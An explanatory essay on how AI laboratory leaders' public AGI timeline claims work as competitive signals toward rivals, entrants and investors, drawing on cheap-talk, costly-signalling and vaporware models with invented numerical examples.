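# AGI Timeline Claims as Competitive Signals Between AI Laboratories

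## What counts as a timeline claim, and who hears it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Several companies have made it their stated goal. Those that train the most capable general AI models are called frontier laboratories, and they include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Their leaders often make timeline claims, which are public statements about when they expect AGI to arrive or how close their own company has come to it.

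Frontier laboratories compete with one another for customers, researchers, capital and chips, and they hear one another's timeline claims. So do people thinking of founding a new laboratory, investors who might fund one, and companies that rent out data centres. A timeline claim can therefore affect competition even when the speaker is sincere and has no competitive aim.

### What companies mean by AGI

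The term AGI is older than most of the companies. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, quotes a 1997 definition from work on international security, which describes AGI as systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and could replace human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI in more economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers proposed a scale with five levels of AGI. The lowest, "Emerging", requires only that a system match an unskilled person, so a company using that scale could truthfully announce a kind of AGI long before a company using OpenAI's charter could.

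Wiggers (2025), in *OpenAI is turning its attention to 'superintelligence'*, reported that OpenAI and Microsoft, its investor and close partner, had agreed to define AGI financially, as any AI systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. The Decoder, relaying a report by The Information, said the systems must both outperform people at most commercially valuable work and be able to earn early investors around $100 billion. OpenAI was losing money at the time and expected no annual profit before 2029, so on this definition AGI was probably years off, however clever the models became.

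Researchers disagree just as widely about existing AI systems. Musser interviewed Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Joscha Bach for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a September 2026 article in Scientific American. Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, thinks AGI arrived when models mastered language, and had said so in print in 2023. Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to train on the whole internet first.

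Timeline claims are hard to interpret because a company can bring its AGI date forward by several years just by choosing an easier definition, without changing its mind about the technology. In December 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, guessed that AGI would come sooner than most people think and "matter much less". Heath's *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI* interprets this as a change in the definition as much as in the date.

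### Four kinds of claim

A date claim names a year or a span of years. For example, Altman said in September 2025 that he expected "extraordinarily capable models that do things that we ourselves cannot do" by 2030 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, in Fortune). He did not use the charter's definition, and "extraordinarily capable" leaves some room for argument, but people can check the claim in 2030.

A lead claim is a claim that the speaker's company is ahead of its rivals or soon will be. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, called the model the most intelligent and best-aligned in the world ("aligned" meaning, roughly, that a model does what people intend). Outsiders can check part of such a claim, though much depends on which number they look at. The page gave a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar situations. Forlini (2026),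 in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, explained that Astra reached this score with an enhanced set of tools and scored 66% on the standard setup. That was still far above the 30% scored by Claude Opus 5, from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, but the headline number made the lead look larger.

A barrier claim is a claim that only companies with certain resources, or only those already ahead, can reach AGI. In a mild example from January 2025, Altman recalled in *Reflections*, a post on his personal blog, that OpenAI's founders had no idea they "would need such a crazy amount of capital". He was reminiscing, but someone considering a new laboratory could take the remark as a well-placed source's estimate of the cost of entry. Speakers making bolder barrier claims tell newcomers outright that they have no chance.

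The last kind is the arrival claim, that AGI is already here. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made one at the Astra launch on 3 September 2026. According to Axios, in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Brockman told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, and closed the briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." Information Age reported that AI experts soon questioned the claim, but others repeated it. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, recorded the same claim five days later from Huang, whose company's chips OpenAI had used to train Astra. It was Huang's second such declaration of the year, and TechSpot's headline, *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*, points to his commercial interest in the claim.

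### Altman's statement of January 2025

Statements often mix these kinds. In the best-known sentence of *Reflections*, Altman wrote that OpenAI was now "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". The sentence doesn't fit neatly into any of the four kinds, which is partly why it deserves a close reading.

Taken literally, Altman's statement was that OpenAI was confident and had a method for building AGI. He did not say that it had built AGI or had started to. A company could know how to build something and still be unable to afford it for ten years. The next sentence in the post is easier to test. In it, Altman wrote that in 2025 the first AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own, "may" join the workforce and materially change what companies produce. He then named superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, as OpenAI's next aim. Elsewhere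 in the post he remarked that people attack any company "in the lead", which is a lead claim made in passing. He also wrote that there was still much that OpenAI did not know and that it was "still so early", but this qualification spread less widely than the confident claim.

Altman gave no date for AGI and did not say which definition "traditionally" referred to. Wiggers noticed the ambiguity but could only guess that he meant the charter's definition and not the $100 billion one. Altman also did not say how much money or computing power the method would take, whether anyone had tested it at the necessary scale, or whether OpenAI alone had it. "We know how" would be true even if all of OpenAI's competitors knew the same method.

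Each audience had to fill these gaps for itself. Four audiences matter most for the competition.

Possible entrants, and the people who might fund them, could draw opposite conclusions. If OpenAI already had the method, a newcomer would be starting late in a contest that demands enormous capital, and might do better to stay out. But the same sentence could also encourage them, because if AGI has become a matter of engineering, the scientific risk has shrunk for everybody. Altman had thought about this audience before. In an October 2022 email to OpenAI's board, disclosed in Musk v. Altman and reproduced on Willison's weblog, he proposed releasing a small open model, partly because this "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded". The email shows that discouraging entrants was a consideration at the top of the company, but it concerned a product, not a claim, and is no evidence of what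 he intended with a blog post two years later.

Existing rivals learned nothing technical from the sentence, but they could combine it with OpenAI's announcement a month earlier that it was testing o3, one of a new series of models trained to reason through problems at length. *Reflections* opens by calling such models the next paradigm. A rival might conclude that OpenAI expected this approach to lead to AGI, and then copy it, look for a different one, or decide that it was too far behind to compete.

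In principle, a laboratory could even leave the race because a rival is close to AGI. OpenAI's charter promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first. It gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger, and *Planning for AGI and Beyond* later referred to the clause again. A rival that had made the same promise could not have used Altman's sentence to judge whether the trigger had been met, since he gave neither odds nor a date.

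A company with large losses attracts investors almost entirely because of its future. Altman's sentence leaves them with a more comfortable uncertainty, since they no longer have to ask whether AGI is possible, only how long it will take and what it will cost. Al-Sibai called the post "a fresh pitch" in *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Has Figured Out How to Build AGI*.

Timeline claims were hardest to interpret for partners that supply computing power or distribution. Progress towards AGI means more demand for a chip maker's chips and a better product for a distributor to sell. But achieving this shared goal could be bad for Microsoft, because Wiggers reported that its contract would end its access to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. The $100 billion threshold made that a distant prospect, and a source told The Information that Microsoft would in any case keep access to whatever OpenAI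 developed by 2030.

Employees, regulators and the public also heard the sentence, and some reacted more strongly than Altman seems to have wanted. Within two weeks, enthusiasts were reading teasers from OpenAI staff as hints that the company had already reached AGI. Fortune (2025) reported on 20 January that Altman had told these enthusiasts to cut their expectations "100x".

### Forecasts, signals and sincerity

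A forecast is a statement about the future that can be judged by whether it comes true. A timeline claim can also be a signal, meaning a statement or act that changes what listeners believe about the sender. Signals can be judged by what those listeners do next. Anyone can check Altman's 2030 claim as a forecast in 2030, but an investor deciding in the autumn of 2025 could not wait until then. That decision depended on whether the claim was believable at the time.

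A timeline claim can be both a forecast and a competitive signal. Altman may have reported exactly what he believed in January 2025, and a venture capitalist may have turned down a new laboratory because of it. A wildly wrong forecast may cut off a competitor's funding before anybody discovers the error, and accuracy doesn't guarantee that a forecast will influence anyone. A claim that attracts capital also helps fund the work that might make it true.

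The main difficulty is that a company that sincerely expects AGI soon and a company that wants to impress a rival may use the same words. Examining motives does little to separate the two. Altman's record fits sincerity quite well, since OpenAI's founders started the company because they thought AGI was possible, at a time when, as he recalls, most people who noticed gave them no chance. But the 2022 email is also quite consistent with strategy. Most likely he is both sincere and strategic. The same may be true of Huang, who can believe that AGI has arrived and also want to sell more chips. Economists get around the problem by asking what burden a statement places on the sender. They distinguish cheap talk, which places no burden on the sender and which nobody can check on hearing it, from costly signals, which would burden the sender more if the claim behind them were false.

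### Three tests

Three questions can do some of the work that mind-reading cannot. They concern things an outsider can observe, at least in part.

One test of a timeline claim is whether it changed after a competitive event. If a company's leaders bring their dates forward just after a rival's success, with no new result of their own, competition is a plausible cause. The test needs a baseline because claims also change for other reasons. In two weeks in January 2025, Altman went from saying OpenAI was "confident" it knew how to build AGI to telling people to cut their expectations "100x", before DeepSeek's models shook the stock market at the end of the month. The definition of AGI must also stay the same, or a change of vocabulary will look like a change of timeline.

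Altman risked very little if his January 2025 sentence proved false, because it had no date or stated definition, and the dated prediction beside it was qualified with "may". Brockman's arrival claim carried less risk than it once would have. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes a report in The New Stack that Brockman, when asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler concluded that using the word for marketing no longer had a downside. It is also easy to back away from such a claim. Altman told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it", and a few days later, according to *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*, a short item in The Verge, he explained that he had meant this spiritually, not literally.

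Whether the listener acted differently is the hardest of the three questions to answer, because it requires knowing what the listener would have done anyway. Axios noted that Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced updates to their leading models in the week of Brockman's claim, but this is weak evidence of a response because companies prepare such releases for months. Better evidence would be an investor who gave the claim as a reason for pulling out, or a rival that dropped a project it had already paid for.

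## When can an unproven claim change what a competitor does?

A company that drops a project because of a rival chief executive's claim must have had a reason to believe the claim. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on other people's decisions, offers two possible reasons. First, the speaker and the listener may want much the same thing, so the speaker gains little by misleading. Second, making the claim may have hurt the speaker more if it were false.

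### Cheap talk

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something and sends a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. The message itself has no direct effect on either side's payoff. When their interests differ, the sender reports only a range in which the truth lies. The message can carry more information when their interests are closer.

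A vague claim about AGI timelines can be credible even when a precise date would not be. Suppose, as an invented example, that everyone agrees AGI is between 0 and 20 years away, with every date equally likely, and only the laboratory knows the true figure. The laboratory wants an investor to believe in a date two years earlier than the truth. Precise dates are then useless, because if the investor took them at face value, the laboratory would subtract two years, the investor would learn to add two, the laboratory would subtract four, and so on. But the laboratory can still credibly say "soon" for anything up to 14 years and "not soon" for anything longer. An investor who hears "soon" estimates 7 years, and one who hears "not soon" estimates 17. A laboratory whose true figure is 15 wants the investor to believe 13, which is closer to 17 than to 7, so it tells the truth. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell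 and Rabin, 1996) explains that the only exaggerations available to a speaker may be too large to benefit the speaker. If the laboratory wanted the investor to be five or more years too optimistic, even these two vague messages would not be credible.

A laboratory that gives a vague timeline is therefore not always being evasive. In this example, "soon" covers 14 of the 20 years, but it is the most precise claim the laboratory can make and still be believed.

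Persuading a possible entrant is harder. Farrell and Rabin's test is whether the speaker wants the listener to believe the claim only when it is true. A job applicant who would enjoy a demanding job only if she had the ability for it can simply tell the employer how able she is. If she wants the job regardless of her ability because it pays better, the employer learns nothing from her claim. A leading laboratory facing an entrant is like the second applicant, because it would like the entrant to think AGI is close whether or not it is.

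Farrell and Rabin also point out that ignoring all cheap talk is always consistent with rationality, but that people don't do this. People start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. They also seem to lie less than game theory predicts. A newcomer who is inclined to believe a famous founder may well be deterred by a claim that a more skeptical newcomer would ignore.

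### Costly signals

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, studied listeners who cannot rely on the speaker's good will. In his numerical example, some workers produce 1 unit of value and others produce 2, and employers cannot tell them apart before hiring. Education y costs the less productive workers y and the more productive workers y/2. Employers pay 2 to anyone whose education reaches a level y\* and 1 to everyone else.

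A less productive worker would earn 2 − y\* after paying for the education and 1 without it, so they don't study if y\* is above 1. A more productive worker would keep 2 − y\*/2 after paying, so they study if y\* is below 2. With any threshold between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers study, and employers can infer productivity from the diploma even though education doesn't make anyone more productive in this example. Economists call this separating. If education cost both groups the same, they would all make the same choice and employers would learn nothing, which is called pooling.

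An expensive act supports a claim only if it is more expensive, or less rewarding, for a sender whose claim is false. Spence also remarked that people who acquire an education need not think of themselves as signalling, since they may study just because it pays. Likewise, laboratory leaders who build a data centre because they sincerely expect AGI need not think of it as a signal.

### An entry decision in numbers

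These figures are also invented. A newcomer is deciding whether to challenge a leading laboratory. Entry costs $2 billion and the prize is $10 billion. The newcomer has a 40% chance of winning if the leader is far from AGI and a 10% chance if the leader is close. The two cases are equally likely, and only the leader knows which is true.

Entry is worth 0.4 × 10 − 2 = $2 billion against a leader who is far from AGI and 0.1 × 10 − 2 = −$1 billion against one who is close. The average is $0.5 billion, so the newcomer enters.

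If every leader says "we are close", whether or not it is true, the newcomer learns nothing from the claim and enters as before. The newcomer stays out only if its expected payoff from entering, 2(1 − p) − p, is negative, where p is the chance it gives to the leader being close. This requires p to be above 2/3. Suppose that leaders who are close always say so, and that a share f of those who are far away say it too. The chance that a leader making the claim is close is then 1/(1 + f), so the claim keeps the newcomer out only if f is below one half.

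| Share of far-away leaders who falsely say "close" | Chance that a leader who says it is close | Value of entry | Newcomer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | −$1.0 billion | Stay out |
| 25% | 80% | −$0.4 billion | Stay out |
| 50% | 67% | 0 | Either |
| 75% | 57% | +$0.3 billion | Enter |
| 100% | 50% | +$0.5 billion | Enter |

The claim can therefore deter entry even if a fair number of leaders lie, but nothing limits how many do. Suppose that keeping the newcomer out is worth $3 billion to a leader. If newcomers stayed out whenever they heard the claim, every leader far from AGI could gain $3 billion by making it. They would all make it, and newcomers would stop believing it.

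A penalty for lying can prevent this. Once the expected penalty exceeds $3 billion, lying is unprofitable, so only leaders who are close make the claim, and a newcomer who hears it stays out. The expected penalty is the size of the loss times the chance of exposure, so a loss of $5 billion is enough only if exposure is more than 60% likely. Smaller penalties deter some of the lying. With an expected penalty of $1 billion, the outcome is stable when half of the far-away leaders bluff and newcomers who hear the claim stay out a third of the time. Economists have modelled similar bluffs involving vaporware, products that a firm announces and then delivers very late or never.

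Whether the claim deters the newcomer also depends on what the newcomer believed beforehand. If it had put the chance that the leader was close at only 20%, the claim would deter it only if fewer than one in eight far-away leaders made the claim falsely. At 60%, the claim would deter it even if almost three quarters of them did. Bold timeline claims should therefore work best on people who already partly believe them.

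The example holds the prize fixed at $10 billion. This is a big simplification, because news that AGI is close could also make the prize look larger and attract new competitors.

### When investors are listening too

Possible entrants are rarely the only people listening when laboratory leaders speak. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, Farrell and Gibbons (1989) studied a sender whose claim is heard by two audiences and affects the sender's payoff only through their reactions. The sender adds up the gains and losses from both reactions and tells the truth in public if honesty brings a net gain, even if it brings a loss with one audience.

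Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a firm whose public statements reach both a potential entrant and the capital market. The firm would always like to discourage the entrant, but has reason to be honest with investors. If investors matter more to it, its statements stay honest enough for the entrant to learn something from them. If deterring entry matters more, investors can't learn anything from the statements either, which Farrell and Gibbons call subversion.

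In the entry example, honesty costs a leader that is far from AGI $3 billion, because the newcomer then enters. But honesty also keeps investors who would withdraw their money if they felt misled. If that is worth $4 billion to the leader, it tells the truth in public. If it is worth only $1 billion, the leader bluffs in public, although it would have told investors the truth in a private meeting. A laboratory's private statements to investors could therefore be a better guide to how close it is to AGI than its chief executive's interviews.

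A laboratory may report truthfully to two audiences at once even if it would mislead either one alone. Suppose it has tried a new training method, and news of success would please investors but also attract competitors. The laboratory would always report success if it were speaking only to investors, and always report failure if it were speaking only to competitors. The extra competition would cost it $3 billion whether or not the method works, while investors' enthusiasm would be worth $4 billion if the method works and $2 billion if it doesn't, because disappointed investors soon leave. The laboratory then gains $1 billion by announcing a real success and loses $1 billion by announcing a false one, so both audiences can believe the announcement. They can believe it only because investors' enthusiasm is worth less when the news is false. If it were worth $4 billion in both cases, the laboratory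 would announce a success regardless.

A laboratory that claims to be close to AGI and hard to catch faces no such conflict. According to The Information, many researchers believe that once one laboratory has AI that can speed up AI research, the others will find it difficult to catch up. For anyone who believes this, "we are nearly there" is good news for the laboratory's investors and bad news for a newcomer, and the laboratory gains from both reactions. The claim is therefore harder to believe when investors are also in the audience. If their reaction is worth $2 billion on top of the $3 billion from deterrence, the expected penalty for lying has to exceed $5 billion, rather than $3 billion, for the claim to be credible.

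Real statements are often a mixture. Newcomers could take Altman's January 2025 remark that OpenAI knew how to build AGI as encouragement or as a warning. The remark's vagueness may also have been useful. Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss who can keep two candidates for one promotion at the firm by giving neither any hint. A laboratory is in a similar position if its investors hope that AGI is near and its partner has a contract that loses value when AGI arrives.

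Even a huge public funding round may not tell competitors more than talk does. Gertner, Gibbons and Scharfstein (1988), in *Simultaneous Signalling to the Capital and Product Markets*, modelled a firm whose financing contract is visible to both the capital market and a competitor. Earlier work had concentrated on separating outcomes, in which strong and weak firms choose different contracts, but they found that the reasonable outcomes are often all pooling, in which both choose the same one. The reasonable outcomes are those that give the firm the highest gross profits on average, before it knows whether it will be strong or weak.

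Applied to the entry example, this suggests that leaders reveal most when newcomers do not yet fear them. If a newcomer sees a 50% chance that the leader is "close", it enters unless it learns more. Learning the truth keeps it out half the time, which is worth $1.5 billion to the leader on average. If the newcomer already puts the chance at 80%, it stays out without any news, so concealment is worth the full $3 billion and revealing the truth only $2.4 billion. An established leader might well prefer funding rounds that reveal nothing about its progress to outsiders.

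Battaglini and Makarov's *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* tested the theory of audiences by having people play such games in a laboratory, and found some support for it. Senders conveyed more information in games where a separating outcome existed than in games where only meaningless talk was stable, and adding a second audience changed how senders and receivers communicated. Chief executives and venture capitalists may not behave like the experimental subjects.

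### What can make a timeline claim costly

Most timeline claims have some consequences for the company making them but can't be fully proven. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* covers such cases, in which people can lie but are directly worse off for doing so. For AI companies, the harm can come from spending, a demonstration, damage to their reputation or a deadline that others can check. Securities law can add to it when a false statement misleads investors.

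Spending makes a laboratory's claim to be close to AGI more credible if the spending pays off only when the claim is true. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion and would earn $14 billion for a leading laboratory that is close to AGI, but only $6 billion for one that is far from it. Suppose also that deterring competitors is worth $3 billion to the leader. A leader far from AGI would not build the data centre as a bluff, because it would lose $4 billion to gain $3 billion. But if it could rent out the spare capacity and raise its earnings to $8 billion, it would lose only $2 billion, and the bluff would be profitable.

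AI chips seem easy to put to other uses. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August 2026, the computing power it allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in a week. Other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). This shift happened within one company over a few days, but it fits the worry that data centres are useful whether or not AGI is near. An announced plan is an even weaker signal, since a company can cancel it.

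A demonstration is hard to fake for long. A laboratory can choose what to show, but outsiders can see whether the system works. They still cannot see how much work remains before AGI, which is what a timeline claim is about. A demonstration also gives existing rivals something to copy, so a laboratory that is ahead may prefer not to give one.

Reputation should matter for people as prominent as Altman. Spence argued that job seekers need costly signals because they are too obscure and enter the market too rarely to build a reputation. The leaders of AI companies speak often, and people remember what they said. But a reputation is only worth protecting if the speaker expects to need it later, and a founder who thinks AGI will settle the competition within three years has little reason to worry about looking foolish in five.

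### OpenAI's two deadlines

A speaker who attaches a deadline to a claim can be embarrassed by it sooner. OpenAI set two deadlines in a livestream on 28 October 2025. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, reproduced Altman's summary, which described them as internal goals: an automated AI research intern by September 2026, running on hundreds of thousands of GPUs (the chips that train and run AI models), and "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. The Information remarked on how specific the prediction was. It was certainly more specific than "we know how to build AGI", because it named two months and described what OpenAI should have by each.

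Investors were an obvious audience for the goals. Bellan's *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028* (2025) noted that OpenAI finished converting to a public benefit corporation on the same day, which made it easier for the company to raise capital. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* reported the goals together with OpenAI's $1.4 trillion computing plans.

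Altman wrote, "We may totally fail at this goal", and in the livestream he had called the dates only "plausible", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. The warning was probably honest, and it would also have made a missed date less embarrassing.

OpenAI met its first target, announcing on 6 September 2026 that, "according to our measurements", it had a research intern, meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It published a good deal of supporting data. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. Agents' success rates had generally risen between January and July. However, more than half of the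 successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range, which is well short of "a few days", had needed at least one human intervention.

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that the company had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the assessment. The definition had also become more cautious, with the addition of "well-defined" and "under human direction". Neither phrase was in the description that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave The Decoder before the deadline, when he said the intern would be a system that could be given tasks that would take a person a few days. The change is minor, since interns normally work under direction, but it shows how much room a company has when it assesses its own work.

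OpenAI's freedom to choose what counts as success affects how much a competitor should learn from its announcement. Suppose a newcomer thinks there is a 50% chance that OpenAI is on course for its 2028 goal. If a company on course would report success on its intern goal 90% of the time and a company off course would do so 30% of the time, a report of success raises the newcomer's estimate to 75%. If a company off course could report success 80% of the time by picking a definition to suit its results, the estimate rises only to 53%.

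*Reputation, Disclosure, and the Scope of Entry* (Khachatryan and Lukyanov, 2025) describes a related effect in a model where a potential entrant may see a record of how an established firm responded to an earlier rival. When such records become public more often, less capable firms have more reason to imitate capable ones. A strong response then reveals less about the firm, so an entrant who sees one enters more markets than it would if disclosure were less frequent. A strong response still counts in the firm's favour, just as OpenAI's success with the intern should count for something.

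The goal for March 2028 is even more open to interpretation. Bellan's report quoted a description of the automated researcher as a "system capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects". The Decoder described a group of agents that could independently tackle complex problems in mathematics, physics, biology and chemistry, and Fortune (2026) described a system that could set its own research questions. OpenAI's September 2026 post describes its aim as a researcher that works under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment. A system could do that without being useful to a biologist. A newcomer raising money in late 2026 has to decide long before March 2028, without knowing which of these descriptions OpenAI will use when it next assesses its own progress.

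## Can announcing early keep a competitor out?

Decades before OpenAI set a date for its automated researcher, computer companies were promising products they could not yet ship. Economists call such a promise a preannouncement, meaning a public statement about a product well before anyone can buy or use it. Their work on preannouncements is the closest thing to a theory of AGI timeline claims, because in both cases a competitor has to decide whether to invest before it can find out whether the promise is true.

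### How vaporware became a legal question

In the 1960s, IBM announced its System/360 computers long before they were available, and the US Department of Justice accused it of doing so to hurt competitors. *Vaporware* (Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm, 2005) quotes a later defence of IBM by the economist Franklin Fisher and two colleagues, who argued that truthful advance information can only help competition, and that a firm is unlikely to lie deliberately because doing so would ruin its reputation.

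The word "vaporware" came later. The usual story is that a Microsoft engineer used it in 1982 to describe the company's stalled Xenix operating system to the software executive Ann Winblad, and that the newsletter writer Esther Dyson put it into print the following year. In 1995 a federal judge, Stanley Sporkin, warned that Microsoft could use aggressive preannouncements to stay dominant over possibly better products.

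Most preannouncements have an innocent use. Wu, Balasubramanian and Mahajan point out in *When Is a Preannounced New Product Likely to Be Delayed?* that they let customers and partners prepare, inform the stock market and show that a firm is at the cutting edge. Preannouncements can also hurt the firm that makes them. Osborne Computer announced its next machine too early, customers stopped buying the current one, and the company filed for bankruptcy.

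### Promising a date that is too early

Bayus, Jain and Rao (2001), in *Truth or Consequences*, asked whether a firm might miss its launch dates on purpose. In their model, only the firm knows its development costs. It announces a launch date, a potential competitor decides whether to develop a rival product, and the firm incurs a penalty if it ships late. An early date can deter the competitor because it signals low costs.

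In an invented example, a firm with low costs would normally ship in month 10 and a firm with high costs in month 14. The competitor stays out only if it thinks the firm has low costs, and keeping it out is worth $6 million to either type of firm. Each month of delay beyond the promised date costs the firm $1 million.

If the low-cost firm honestly promises month 10, the high-cost firm can make the same promise, ship four months late, and pay $4 million to gain $6 million, so the promise doesn't convince the competitor. But if the low-cost firm promises month 7, copying it would cost the high-cost firm $7 million, more than the gain, while the low-cost firm pays only $3 million. The competitor now believes that the firm has low costs and stays out, even though it can work out that the product will arrive in month 10.

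In this example, the false date is an expensive way of proving something true, and it fools nobody. A firm with costs so low that it would ship in month 6 can promise month 6, because no other firm can afford to match that date. A high-cost firm has no reason to promise anything other than month 14. This is why firms with very low or high costs give accurate dates in the model, and the intentional vaporware comes from firms in between.

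Bayus, Jain and Rao also collected data on 123 important software products from 1985 to 1995. Gill (2004), in *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results*, reports that firms announced 60% of these products at least six months before launch, and 22% at least a year before. The products arrived 3.5 months late on average. The length of the delay had almost no correlation (r = 0.02) with how far ahead the firm had announced the product.

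If the delays were honest forecasting errors, one would expect more distant dates to be less accurate. The missing correlation therefore suggests that some firms knew their dates were wrong, but it doesn't prove this. Firms may only announce far ahead when they understand the product well, and much of the delay may come from final testing, which every product has to go through. The average delay also leaves out vaporware that never shipped.

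Wu and colleagues surveyed managers at hardware, software and telecommunications companies and analysed 113 preannouncements. About 70% of the announced products were late, by an average of 9.3 weeks. Delays were longer when the firm had used the announcement to pre-empt or answer a competitor.

This looks like better evidence of strategic behaviour, but Wu and colleagues also offer a more innocent explanation. A firm that wants to spoil a competitor's launch has to make its announcement around the time of that launch, even if its own product is at a very early stage, and it may sincerely hope to finish on time. More innovative products were also later. Heads of marketing typically filled in the survey about their own companies, and only 16.4% of recipients replied, so I would not put much weight on the exact figures.

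### Where the penalty comes from

The month 7 promise works only because being late hurts the firm. Choi and colleagues object that Bayus, Jain and Rao simply assumed this harm, and they built a model in which it comes from damage to the firm's reputation. The audience in their model is customers, not competitors.

A firm releases two products, one after the other. It knows how likely it is to develop a good product each time, but customers don't. Before each launch, the firm learns whether the new product is good or mediocre and makes a claim about its quality. Customers then choose whether to wait for it or buy an existing alternative, and the firm always wants them to wait. Nobody punishes the firm for lying, but customers remember a lie when it announces the second product.

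Suppose, with invented numbers, that a customer who waits is worth $3 to the firm if the product is good and $1 if it is mediocre. A firm with a mediocre first product can lie and gain 100 customers, worth $100, but it will lose 60 customers for its second product. If the second product has a 20% chance of being good, each of those 60 customers is worth $1.40 on average, so the firm loses $84 and is better off lying. If the chance is 60%, each is worth $2.20, so the firm would lose $132 and it tells the truth. Lying is profitable only when the chance is below one in three.

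In the model, more innovative firms are more honest because they have more to sell later. Customers can't fully trust an announcement of a good product, but they still learn something from it, and on average they are better off than if the government banned such announcements. This only partly supports Fisher's defence of IBM, because weaker firms do lie. Customers also learn nothing from the announcement of the second product, because the firm has no later sales to protect.

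### Keeping the competitor guessing

A bluff can deter entry even when everyone knows that all firms bluff. Haan (2003), in *Vaporware as a Means of Entry Deterrence*, studied an established firm that alone knows whether it will have a new version of its product. A potential entrant would make money only if there is no new version. The entrant watches the firm's behaviour in the first period and then decides whether to enter.

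The proofs in Haan's *Supplemental Materials* show how the bluff works. If everybody knew whether a firm had a new version on the way, a firm with one would sell its old product to half the market, and a firm without one would sell to slightly less, 5/11. The entrant could tell them apart by this difference in sales. But the firm without a new version prefers to sell to half the market too, which hides that it has none. Haan found no equilibrium in which the two kinds of firm behave differently.

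In this pooling outcome, firms with and without a new version make the same announcement, so the entrant has only its earlier beliefs to go on. If entry costs half of what the entrant would earn against a firm with no new version, it stays out if it thinks the chance of facing such a firm is below 50%. The vaporware keeps the entrant from learning that the firm has no new version, but it doesn't make the entrant think a new version is more likely than before.

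Customers lose on average in this model. Even when the firm really does have a new version, its customers can lose by paying too much for an old one that is about to be superseded. But the chance to bluff also raises the firm's expected profits, which makes research more attractive, so Haan concluded that the overall effect on welfare is ambiguous.

In Haan's model, the entrant is unsure what product the established firm has. If the entrant is also unsure whether the market is worth entering, an announcement can backfire. Ofek and Turut (2013), in *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware*, model an established firm and a potential entrant that each have a private estimate of a new product's market. Announcing the product warns the entrant that it will face competition, but staying silent can also deter entry by leaving the impression that the market is poor.

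Whether announcing early is the better choice depends partly on how well the established firm forecasts the market. An entrant learns little about the market from a poor forecaster's announcement, so the announcement works mainly as a warning, and such a firm prefers to bluff if it gains little from stimulating demand early. A good forecaster that gains little from early demand prefers to say nothing, even when it is developing the product, because the entrant would take an announcement as a sign that the market is worth entering. If early demand is valuable enough, a good forecaster announces its plans truthfully, even without the penalty for lying that firms face in Bayus, Jain and Rao's model.

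### Showing real results

A company can also try to discourage competitors by showing them its results. Results are more convincing than a promise, but revealing them may help competitors catch up. Gill modelled this trade-off in a research race with two stages. The leader has finished the first stage and the follower has not. The leader can abandon the project or pay to continue, and it can publish its result or keep it secret. The follower sees only whether the leader publishes. It then finishes its own first stage and decides whether to continue.

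Publishing costs the leader a small amount, which would be wasted if the leader were about to give up. A published result is therefore a sign that the leader will continue, which makes the follower more reluctant to continue. But if the leader's result is better than the follower's, the follower can also use it to close part of the gap. Boeing made its commitment public in this way in January 2003, when it named its planned aircraft the 7E7 and said the name signalled its commitment to developing it. It later published technical details, including the wing materials.

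An invented example using Gill's equations shows why the leader may publish a good result but hide an excellent one. Results range from 0 to 1, and better results lead to a more valuable final product. The second stage costs 0.45. A perfect product earns 1 for a firm with no competitor, and having a competitor cuts a firm's earnings by 40%. Publishing lets the follower close 80% of the gap with the leader.

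A follower that knows the leader is continuing needs a result of at least 0.5 to continue. A follower that sees no publication can't tell whether the leader has abandoned the project, so it continues with any result above about 0.31. If the leader publishes a result of 0.52, a follower with 0.4 improves to just under 0.5 and drops out, although it would have continued without the publication. But if the leader publishes a result of 0.9, a follower with only 0.2 improves to 0.76 and continues, although it would otherwise have dropped out. The leader's best policy is to abandon the project if its result is below about 0.13, publish a result between about 0.13 and 0.55, and keep a better result secret.

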